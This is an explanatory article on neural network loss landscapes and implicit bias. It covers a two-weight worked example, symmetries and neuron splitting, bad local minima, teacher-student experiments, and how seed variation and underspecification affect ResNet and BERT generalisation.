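# Which minimum does gradient descent reach? Local and global analysis of loss landscapes in deep learning

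## What does it mean to ask which minimum training reaches?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs match a set of examples. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong outputs over those examples, and the test loss is the same average over examples not used in training. For a fixed set of training data, the training loss depends only on the parameters, and researchers call this function of the parameters the loss landscape. In a large network, a vast number of parameter settings share the lowest training loss, and a training run returns one of them. Which one it returns, and why, is still mostly unsettled for the networks people use in practice.

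Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss L, one slope for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The method takes repeated steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same kind of step but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation and adds noise. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, so the parameters follow a smooth curve with velocity −∇L(θ). Nobody trains a large network this way, but theorists use gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly.

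A parameter setting where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, and gradient descent that lands exactly on one stays there. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give the usual classification. The loss at a local minimum is no higher than at any nearby point, and the loss at a global minimum is no higher than at any other point. A saddle is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at a point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. A basin is a region from which plain downhill motion always leads to the same connected set of minima.

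The definition of a basin refers to a set of minima because large networks rarely have isolated minima. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Huang and Deng write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) that the global minima of such networks typically form connected manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces, often of very many dimensions) rather than isolated points. So even if we know that training reached a global minimum, we know very little about where it ended.

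### A network with two weights

The smallest example with a whole curve of minima has two weights, x and y. The network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and does nothing else. Give it one training example, input 1 with target output 1, and take half the squared error as the loss:

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this system as a building block of deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Sun and colleagues use the same loss, without the ½, as their first toy landscape.

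The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when xy = 1. The minima therefore form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The only other stationary point is the origin, a saddle with loss ½, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

The Hessian has y² and x² on the diagonal and 2xy − 1 off the diagonal. On the hyperbola xy = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0 and the trace is x² + y². The eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix multiply to the determinant and add up to the trace, so they are 0 and x² + y². The eigenvalue 0 has eigenvector (x, −y), which is tangent to the curve, and x² + y² has eigenvector (y, x), which is perpendicular to it.

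The sharpness of a minimum depends on its position on the curve. It is 2 at (1, 1), the lowest value on the curve, and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). It has no upper limit, which Gan notes in *Product-Stability* (2026) is true for every loss that depends only on the product xy and has a curved minimum. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that for a product of any number of weights, the flattest minimum is the one where all the factors are equal, as they are at (1, 1).

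Now pick a starting point and let gradient flow run. The weights obey

dx/dt = −y(xy − 1)

dy/dt = −x(xy − 1)

Multiply the equation for x by 2x, the equation for y by 2y, and subtract. The right-hand sides cancel:

d(x² − y²)/dt = 0

The difference x² − y² keeps its starting value C throughout the run. The product obeys d(xy)/dt = (x² + y²)(1 − xy), so it moves steadily towards 1. The path follows the curve x² − y² = C until it meets xy = 1.

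Algebra gives the meeting point. For any two numbers, (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4(xy)². At the end xy = 1, and therefore

sharpness = x² + y² = √(C² + 4)

x² = ½(C + √(C² + 4))

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) derives the version of this for two weight vectors in place of two single weights. From the start (2, 0.1), C is 4 − 0.01 = 3.99, so the sharpness at the end is √19.92 = 4.46 and the weights are about (2.06, 0.49). Here are this start and three others:

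| Start | Loss at the start | C = x² − y² | End point | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.32 | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.46 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.005 | 0.19 | (1.05, 0.95) | 2.01 |
| (2, −1) | 4.5 | 3 | (1.82, 0.55) | 3.61 |
| (−1, −0.9) | 0.005 | 0.19 | (−1.05, −0.95) | 2.01 |

All four runs end with zero loss, but the loss rises more steeply around some end points than others. Moving 0.1 perpendicular to the curve raises the loss by roughly 0.022 at (2.06, 0.49) and by roughly 0.010 at (1.05, 0.95). The runs also converge at different speeds, because near the end the error 1 − xy shrinks at the rate x² + y². *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) starts with this scalar case and extends the argument to linear networks with one hidden layer.

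The run from (−1, −0.9) ends on the other branch because d(x + y)/dt = (x + y)(1 − xy), so x + y can never change sign. Each branch has as its basin the half-plane on its side of the line x + y = 0, and a run that starts exactly on that line converges to the saddle at the origin. The basin therefore determines which branch a run reaches, but not which of the infinitely many minima on that branch.

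Gradient flow need not go to the nearest minimum. From (2, −1), it ends at (1.82, 0.55), with x lower than where it started. The minimum nearest to the starting point is about (2.28, 0.44), with sharpness 5.4.

### How far the conserved quantity carries

Saxe and colleagues trace the constant to a symmetry. Multiplying x by any nonzero factor and dividing y by the same factor leaves their product, and hence the loss, unchanged. Noether's theorem, a result from physics that links symmetries to conserved quantities, then gives x² − y² as the constant. Larger networks have conserved quantities of the same kind. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats them as labels for training paths, linking each path's starting point to the minimum where it ends. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) uses one to bound the final sharpness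 of a two-layer model in terms of its initialisation and data.

The two-weight network is unusual in that its minima form a one-dimensional curve, so one constant is just enough to single out a point on each branch. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) presents an algorithm that counts the independent conservation laws of a given model. For a number of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the algorithm found only the laws already known. With one hidden layer and no bias terms, each hidden unit has one such law, which conserves the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. A network of this kind with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 101,000 weights and 1,000 constants. If it fits 10,000 examples exactly, one would expect its solutions to form a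 set of about 91,000 dimensions, so the constants restrict the end point but are far too few to determine it.

The training rule matters as well as the start. With steps of finite size, Gan shows, each step multiplies x² − y² by a factor that for this loss is 1 − η²(xy − 1)². From (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1 the total drift is small: the run ends with sharpness 4.43 where gradient flow gives 4.46. (Large steps do much more than this, since they can make sharp minima unstable.)

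Weight decay changes the outcome far more. It adds a term to the loss, here (λ/2)(x² + y²), that pulls all weights towards zero. Under gradient flow, x² − y² then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this for a wide class of models with the same kind of symmetry. With λ = 0.01, the run from (2, 0.1) first moves close to (2.06, 0.49), then moves slowly along the hyperbola towards (0.995, 0.995), taking about 115 units of time to cut x² − y² to a tenth. Even with the same start and data, the end point therefore depends on weight decay and on when training stops.

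### Local and global analysis

Take any minimum (a, 1/a) on the hyperbola and write the loss in terms of displacements u and v from it:

L = ½(u/a + av + uv)²

This is the Taylor expansion of the loss around that minimum, and it is exact because L is a polynomial. It fully describes the loss around the minimum, including the flat direction, the curvature across the curve, and the rise in loss for a displacement of any size. But the formula holds for every nonzero a, including 2.06 and 1.05, and it does not include the starting point or the training rule, so it cannot determine which minimum training reaches.

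An exact expansion of this polynomial determines the loss everywhere, so in principle one could compute every training path from it. The computation would still need a starting point and an update rule, which the expansion does not provide, and it would have to follow the path over a distance. Practical expansions also stop after the second-order terms and are reliable only close to the point of expansion.

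Local analysis examines the shape of the loss near one chosen point. Global analysis compares different points or regions, including how they connect and how training reaches them. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) made a similar distinction in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, which measured thousands of trained networks. Their local measures were the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. Their global measures were whether a low-loss path joins networks from separate training runs and how similar those networks' outputs are.

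The hypothesis-selection gap (a descriptive label, not an established term) is the difference between knowing the local shape of every candidate solution and knowing which one training returns. Even a global result can leave this gap open. Sun and colleagues, for example, split an optimiser's error into a part due to stopping too soon and a part due to converging to a point with higher loss than the global minimum. For the two-weight network, both parts are zero at every point of the hyperbola, so this analysis shows whether training can succeed but not which point it reaches.

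For gradient flow, a map from starting points to end points closes the gap. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, call the value of this map the gradient flow solution, the point that the flow would reach from a given parameter setting. For ½(xy − 1)², the formula for x² above and the sign of x + y together give this map explicitly.

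Every minimum on the hyperbola multiplies the input by 1, so all of them compute the same function and have the same test loss. In general, minima can differ in both. For example, a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on a single example, input (1, 2) with target 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, ½) both fit it perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) their outputs are 1 and 0. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, asks of such cases, "Among all zero-error solutions, which one does gradient descent find?" For linear models like this one, gradient flow from zero is known to end at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhao stresses that whether training reaches zero error is logically separate from which zero-error solution it reaches, and that many theorems about the end point assume that training reaches zero error.

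A full answer would start from the distribution of starting weights, the update rule with its step size and noise, any penalty term, and the time at which training stops. From these it would derive how likely training is to reach each part of the set of minima, including both the basin and the position within it. It would then derive which function the network computes there, since the test loss depends on that function. For the two-weight network under gradient flow, this takes a few lines. If both starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, half the runs end on each branch and C has a standard deviation of 0.02. A typical run ends within 0.01 of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two flattest minima, even though the loss has no term that favors flatness. Such a preference is an implicit bias of the training method, and it depends on the starting distribution.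 With a standard deviation of 2, the end points scatter far along both branches. For neural networks in general, Zhao still lists finding implicit biases that are predictive and that hold when the details of training change as an open problem.

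## What shape do the sets of stationary points have?

The two-weight network must satisfy one equation, xy = 1, so its minima form a curve, which has 2 − 1 = 1 dimension. The same subtraction works for large networks. Fitting the training data exactly imposes d scalar constraints, one for each output on each example. Each constraint normally removes one dimension, so a network with n parameters has an (n − d)-dimensional set of exact solutions. For example, a network with 1,000,000 parameters that fits 5,000 images, with ten outputs each, must meet 50,000 constraints, which leaves a set of 950,000 dimensions.

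*The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) restates the theorem behind this count, which Cooper first proved in 2018. The theorem covers feedforward networks with squared loss and a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), and it assumes that the network can fit the data exactly. For almost every list of d target values, the global minima then form a smooth manifold of dimension n − d, possibly in several pieces. This is because, by Sard's theorem, the gradients of the d outputs are linearly independent at every exact solution for almost all targets, so each of the d constraints removes one dimension. The Hessian at such a solution has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. In the example, the loss curves upwards in 50,000 directions and is flat to second order in the other 950,000.

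### Sets that cross themselves

The two-weight network has one exceptional target, 0. Its loss is then ½x²y², and the minima are the two coordinate axes, where xy = 0. Away from the origin, this set is locally a smooth curve, like the hyperbola xy = 1, and the Hessian at (a, 0) has eigenvalues 0 and a². At the origin the axes cross, both eigenvalues are zero, and moving to (t, t) raises the loss by only ½t⁴. Changing the target from 0 to 0.01 removes the crossing, and the minima again form a hyperbola, whose branches pass within about 0.14 of the origin.

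Crossings like this appear whenever a network has a unit that is not needed to fit the data. A tanh unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a adds a·tanh(wx) to the output, which is zero for every input exactly when aw = 0. So if the other units already fit the data, the settings of the spare unit that preserve the fit form the same cross. This happens when a smaller network generated the labels, but almost never when the labels are noisy. The crossing also changes the volume of nearly optimal parameters around it, which the local learning coefficient measures.

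Cooper also found crossing sets among stationary points that are not global minima. If a network has at least two hidden layers and an activation function that is zero at zero, and its last weight matrix, one earlier weight matrix and certain biases are all zero, then it outputs the same constant for every input. For the right constant, the gradient vanishes. Each choice of which earlier matrix is zero gives a different linear space of stationary points, and all these spaces intersect. With at least three hidden layers and two earlier matrices at zero, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and all the others are zero. The guarantee of escape from saddles that Cooper cites requires a negative eigenvalue, so it does not apply to these points.

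### Copies from symmetry

Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If they are tanh units, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Ten units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of flips, so a typical solution belongs to a family of 10! × 2¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 billion equivalent solutions. ReLU units have no sign symmetry, but each has the scaling symmetry of the two-weight network, restricted to positive factors. This creates continuous sets of equivalent solutions, with one dimension per hidden unit.

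The 3.7 billion copies have little effect on which function training finds, because they all compute the same one. Training is equally likely to reach each copy, since standard initialisation draws every unit's weights from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Scaled copies also compute the same function, but they differ in sharpness, as the points on the hyperbola do.

Permutation symmetry also restricts the training path. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove that gradient flow keeps two units identical if they start identical, and that if all units start different, no two become identical in finite time. They illustrate this with a loss function of two interchangeable weights, whose minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the first weight starts smaller, it stays smaller, so the run can reach only the minimum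 at (1, 2).

### Splitting a neuron

We can replace a hidden unit that has incoming weights w and outgoing weight v with two units that both have incoming weights w, one with outgoing weight λv and the other with (1 − λ)v. Their contributions add up to that of the original unit for every λ, so the function and the loss stay the same.

If the original network is at a stationary point, the wider one is too. The derivative of the loss with respect to either new outgoing weight equals the old derivative with respect to v, which is zero. The derivatives with respect to the new incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the old ones, which are also zero. Since λ can be any real number, one isolated stationary point becomes a straight line of them, and splitting the neuron into k copies gives a flat set of k − 1 dimensions. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary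 Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call this set a stationary plateau.

Splitting a unit can connect isolated solutions. Suppose the smallest network that reaches zero loss on a task has r hidden units and a single solution up to reordering, so that its global minima are r! separate points. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one unit connects them all. The extra unit starts with outgoing weight zero, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of another unit. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from that unit to the extra one, after which the other unit's incoming weights can change freely. Repeating this produces any reordering without raising the loss. In deeper networks, one extra unit per hidden layer is enough. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and concerns only copies of one solution. It does not address whether low-loss paths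 connect solutions from separate training runs.

The resulting set of minima is a union of flat pieces that cross, which Şimşek and colleagues count. For r = 2 and one extra unit, there are 12 pieces. Two of the three units are duplicates in six of them, and one unit is spare in the other six. For r = 3 and one extra unit, there are 60 pieces, 36 with duplicates and 24 with a spare unit.

Stationary points of narrower networks, which cannot fit the task, also turn into flat pieces in the wider network. These pieces usually cannot include spare units, because when the loss is non-zero, giving a spare unit some outgoing weight would typically lower it immediately. The extra units must then be duplicates, so the number of pieces is the number of ways to assign the m units of the wide network to the units of the narrow one, with each narrow unit getting at least one. Şimşek and colleagues conclude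 that these pieces far outnumber the pieces of the set of minima when the network has few extra units compared with r, and that the reverse holds when it has many.

If r = 10 and each narrower network (1 to 9 units) has just one stationary point up to reordering, the counting rules give about 240 million pieces of global minima and about 1.38 billion pieces of other stationary points for a network with 11 units. With 100 units, the global minima form more than 37,000 times as many pieces as the other stationary points.

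These numbers do not give the probability of reaching a global minimum, which depends on how many starting points flow to each set. Şimşek and colleagues trained students with 5 and 45 hidden units on data from a network with 4, using 50 random starts for each size. The 45-unit students consistently found a global minimum. The 5-unit students did so in only a fraction of runs, even though, under the same simplifying assumption, their minima would form 360 pieces and their other stationary points only 181.

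### Which split points are minima?

A split point can be a minimum or a saddle, and Ding and colleagues determine which for two-layer networks with one output, a twice-differentiable activation function σ and squared loss. The answer depends on a matrix for the original unit, which they call the inner Hessian:

H = v Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ) σ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ

Here xₖ is the k-th training input, yₖ its target and ŷₖ the network's output. To see where H comes from, move the two copies apart, one by (1 − λ)δ and the other by −λδ, where δ is any small change in incoming weights. Weighted by λ and 1 − λ, the two moves add up to zero, so the output does not change to first order. To second order, the loss changes by

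½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ

An even split (λ = ½) gives a change of ⅛δᵀHδ, and λ = 2 gives −δᵀHδ, so the same unit can yield an upward curve at one place on the line and a downward curve at another. For a local minimum of the narrow network with non-zero loss, Ding and colleagues prove the following:

| Inner Hessian | Two copies | More copies |
|---|---|---|
| δᵀHδ always positive | Minimum for 0 < λ < 1, otherwise saddle | Minimum if all fractions are positive, otherwise saddle |
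| δᵀHδ always negative | Minimum for λ < 0 or λ > 1, otherwise saddle | Minimum if exactly one fraction is positive and all others are negative, otherwise saddle |
| δᵀHδ takes both signs | Always saddle | Always saddle |

The fractions are the shares of v that the copies receive, and they add up to 1. If H is not zero but δᵀHδ is zero in some directions, the theorem still guarantees saddles wherever the fractions fit neither of the first two patterns, such as ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓. If small changes to the unit's incoming weights do not change its output on any training example, every split point remains a minimum. Splitting a saddle produces only saddles. At zero loss every error ŷₖ − yₖ is zero, so H is zero and every split point is still a global minimum.

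ReLU networks need a different test, because σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) measures the slope of the loss separately in each direction and calls a point stationary if no direction slopes downwards. In a network with one output, a unit is an escape neuron if its outgoing weight is zero but the loss would fall if its incoming weights changed direction and its outgoing weight became nonzero at the same time. Neither change lowers the loss on its own, but together they lower it in proportion to the square of the step size. Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point of a one-output network is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons. With several outputs, a stationary point without escape neurons is still a local minimum, but some local minima may contain them.

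Wu and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units on five examples, starting from weights of about 0.000005. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 42,000, fell to a second plateau that lasted until about step 152,000, and then fell to a third that lasted until the run ended at step 500,000. The stationary points at the first two plateaus had escape neurons. The stationary point at the third had none, so it was a local minimum, and small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss.

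Splitting a unit also works differently in these networks. When a unit is on a kink, the loss can slope upwards in some direction, and a copy of the unit with a negative share of the outgoing weight makes it slope downwards. The split point is then not stationary, which cannot happen with a smooth activation function.

### Can a very wide network have bad local minima?

A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) surveys theorems that rule out bad minima and constructions that produce them. Extending work by Kawaguchi and others, Laurent and von Brecht (2018) proved that every local minimum is global in deep linear networks with no bottleneck layer. The two-weight network is the smallest example. The proof requires that the network have no activation function,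 so it does not carry over to ordinary networks.

For nonlinear networks, the classical results require a hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. A network with one hidden layer, N units and N examples shows why. Let Z be the N × N matrix of hidden outputs, with one row per example and one column per unit. At a stationary point, the derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights are zero, so Zᵀ(ŷ − y) = 0. If Z is invertible, then ŷ = y and the loss is zero. For sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions like tanh) and distinct inputs, Z is invertible for almost every choice of incoming weights. In 2017, Nguyen and Hein extended the argument to deep networks, showing that the local minima that are not global form a set of measure zero in parameter space. They conjectured that no such minima exist.

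Petzka and Sminchisescu disproved the conjecture with counterexamples that are among the exceptions "almost every" allows. If two hidden units are identical, two columns of Z are equal, so Z is not invertible. One can therefore start from a small network at a bad local minimum where δᵀHδ is always positive, and split a hidden unit into copies with positive fractions until the layer has at least N units. By the first row of the table above, the result is still a local minimum with the same loss. Petzka and Sminchisescu build on a construction of this kind from Fukumizu and Amari (2000) and show that it produces bad minima in deep networks of any width. In the deeper layers, it seems to produce saddles more often than minima.

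These bad minima occupy zero volume, but training can still reach them. If the small network's loss curves upwards in every direction, the wide network's loss curves upwards in every direction except along the flat set. All starting points close enough to the interior of the set then flow to it, and together they occupy positive volume. Petzka and Sminchisescu think training is unlikely to reach these minima from a sensible initialisation, which gives every unit different random weights.

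Petzka and Sminchisescu call a connected set of local minima non-attracting if points arbitrarily close to it have a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. Their example is the function x²(1 − y²), which is zero along the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Every point inside the segment is a local minimum, but moving along the line x = 0 past y = 1 leads to points where any small change in x makes the function negative. For a split unit, the corresponding path runs from λ = ½ to λ = 1, where the minima turn into saddles. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that every bad local minimum belongs to a non-attracting set in very wide networks with sigmoid units and squared loss, provided the layers do not widen again after the wide one. Cooper proves that if every hidden layer has more units than there are examples, no local minimum is isolated. Gradient flow does not follow the flat part of a path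 out of such a set, because the gradient there is zero, but noise in SGD can move the parameters along it.

ReLU networks have simpler bad minima. Petzka and Sminchisescu report a result by Yun and colleagues, who choose weights so that every hidden unit is active on every example. The network then remains a linear function of its input under small weight changes, so if it is already the best linear fit to the data, no small change can improve it. The loss is positive unless a linear function fits the data exactly, however many units the network has. An even simpler case is a network whose units are all inactive on every example. Small changes leave the output constant, so an open region of parameter space has zero gradient.

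The theorems and the constructions are compatible because they either concern different activation functions or differ only on parameter settings of zero volume. Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that, for sigmoid networks, properties of the loss surface are not enough to prove that gradient descent always finds a global minimum. A proof also needs assumptions about the initialisation, the training procedure or the data. Proofs for extremely wide networks, for example, assume a random initialisation and show that gradient flow then reaches a global minimum with high probability.

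### A student with one or two extra units

We need experiments to find out how often training reaches bad minima in networks of moderate width, and the cleanest ones use a teacher and a student. The teacher is a fixed network that generates the targets, and the student is trained to reproduce them. In Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose outputs are summed to give the network's output. The inputs come from a normal distribution, and the loss is averaged over all possible inputs rather than over a finite training set. "Overparameterised" here means that the student has more units than the teacher. The loss depends only on the dot products between weight vectors, so Huang and colleagues could follow gradient flow exactly with a small set of equations for those products.

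When student and teacher have the same width, the runs end at a few distinct loss levels. At the lowest level, each student unit matches one teacher unit. At each higher level, one more student unit is "anti-aligned", meaning it points away from its teacher unit, and the other units shift to compensate until the gradient is zero. This compensation holds the anti-aligned units in place, so the stationary points at the higher levels are stable local minima.

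Huang (2026), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, gives a fuller account of the same work. Huang trained students with 20, 21 and 22 units on a 20-unit teacher, using 1,000 random starts for each width. The 20-unit students often stayed at the high loss levels, and more runs reached the global minimum with each added unit. In a separate batch of 10,000 starts, 5.21% of the 20-unit students reached it. Students with 6 units and a 6-unit teacher reached it in 98.82% of runs, so when student and teacher have equal width, the global minimum becomes much harder to reach as networks grow.

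Huang gives a full breakdown for a teacher with 17 units, again with 10,000 starts per student:

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17-unit student | 18-unit student | 19-unit student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first two columns add up to less than 100% because some runs ended with more anti-aligned units or did not settle. Adding one unit to the student removes the minima with a single anti-aligned unit. Minima with more anti-aligned units remain, but fewer runs reach them. A 17-unit student has 17! isolated global minima, whereas those of an 18-unit student form continuous sets, because it can split a teacher unit's weight vector u between two units as βu and (1 − β)u for any β between 0 and 1.

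The benefit depends on the training rule. When Huang forced every student weight vector to keep a fixed length, 19-unit students never came close to zero loss, because their two extra units could not shrink to zero.

In the 17-unit column, every level is a stable minimum, yet twice as many runs ended at the level with two anti-aligned units as at the global minimum. The equations for the stationary points give the loss at each level, but Huang obtained the percentage of runs ending there only from 10,000 complete runs.

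## Do solutions with the same training loss behave differently?

The minima of a large network can compute different functions, unlike those of the two-weight network. To find out how much this matters, researchers take several networks that fit the training data equally well and compare them on other inputs.

### A start that leads to bad minima

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, compared solutions with the same training loss by changing the starting point. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. To create a bad starting point, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised these labels. They then trained it on the original images with the correct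 labels. Creating the bad starting point does not require the correct labels.

ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy from both random starts and the bad one, although the training losses may not have been exactly equal, because a network can be right with more or less confidence. With plain SGD, its test accuracy averaged 84.8% from random starts and 56.0% from the bad one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the drop reached 40 points for some networks. The five runs from random starts had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so ordinary starts seem to avoid the bad minima.

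The gap nearly disappears with methods that practitioners use routinely. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, and data augmentation trains on randomly cropped and flipped images. ResNet18 had the following test accuracies on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy at or within 0.01 points of 100% in every case:

| Training method | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
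| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas mainly credit regularisation (weight decay and augmentation). But both change the loss, so they do not test which minimum SGD reaches on a fixed landscape. Momentum leaves the loss unchanged and closes almost the whole gap on its own. At the value used here, 0.9, it makes steps up to ten times longer when successive gradients point the same way. Liu et al. note that plain SGD with a very large learning rate might also escape the bad start.

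Plain SGD stayed close to the bad start. The distance between the starting and final weights was 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 from a random start. With all three methods the ratio rose to 12.4, which the paper interprets as an escape to a distant region. However, the ratio can be that high only if the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the distance must come from the weights shrinking.

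### Ordinary runs on similar data

Training runs usually differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Some of the variation in test accuracy between seeds is luck, because a finite test set suits some networks better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences, using two sizes of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a specific task, in this case judging whether two sentences have the same meaning.

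For the smaller model, error on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation across runs of the error over all possible test examples was 0.21 points. The 15% of seeds that did best on one held-out set beat the average by 0.09 points on another. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning is less stable, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation would remain even with an unlimited test set.

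Seeds can matter more on other tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. That is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, some of which is due to the particular examples in the test set.

### Equal scores, different failures

The differences can be much larger on inputs unlike the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper contrasts this with a structural failure, where a misleading cue predicts the label in the training data. For example, a skin cancer classifier may learn to rely on the ink marks that doctors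 draw around suspicious lesions. Identically trained networks should fail in the same way when the failure is structural, whereas those from an underspecified pipeline fail in different ways.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, another image classifier, on ImageNet photos, each with a different random seed, and tested them on distorted images. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times. Accuracy on normal images was a poor predictor of accuracy on distorted ones, so a standard test would not help someone choose the more robust network.

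McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found even larger differences on a language task. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of new MNLI pairs.

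They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some runs got every pair of this kind wrong, while the best run got 66.2% right.

The table compares the spread on similar data with the spread on unfamiliar inputs. Values after ± are standard deviations across runs, and the other entries are ranges.

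| Networks | Similar data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 2.4 on pixelated images |
| 30 BiT networks | 86.2% ± 0.1 | 46.2% ± 1.9 on images with altered contrast |
| 100 BERTs on sentence pairs | 83.6–84.8% | 0–66.2% when subject and object swap places |

The spread in accuracy depends heavily on the type of input. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the brightness of the images, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points. It was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in unusual settings, but two ResNet-50s still gave different answers for 51% of the images. They disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photos from the same classes.

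McCoy and colleagues also found that nearly all runs got some types of sentence pair right and others wrong. For instance, no run scored above 4% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The runs differed most on pairs where the training data seem to favor neither the shortcut nor the correct rule by much. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, but they did not examine the landscape. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later did, and found that the runs that take the shortcut and those that avoid it lie in separate basins.

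Both experiments matched the networks by accuracy on held-out data, not by exact training loss. Developers usually check held-out accuracy before they release a model, so the differences matter for real products. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were fewer images from the new camera, but the extra variation was larger than that would explain (p = 0.007).

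### Do larger language models vary less?

Training a language model from scratch many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked.

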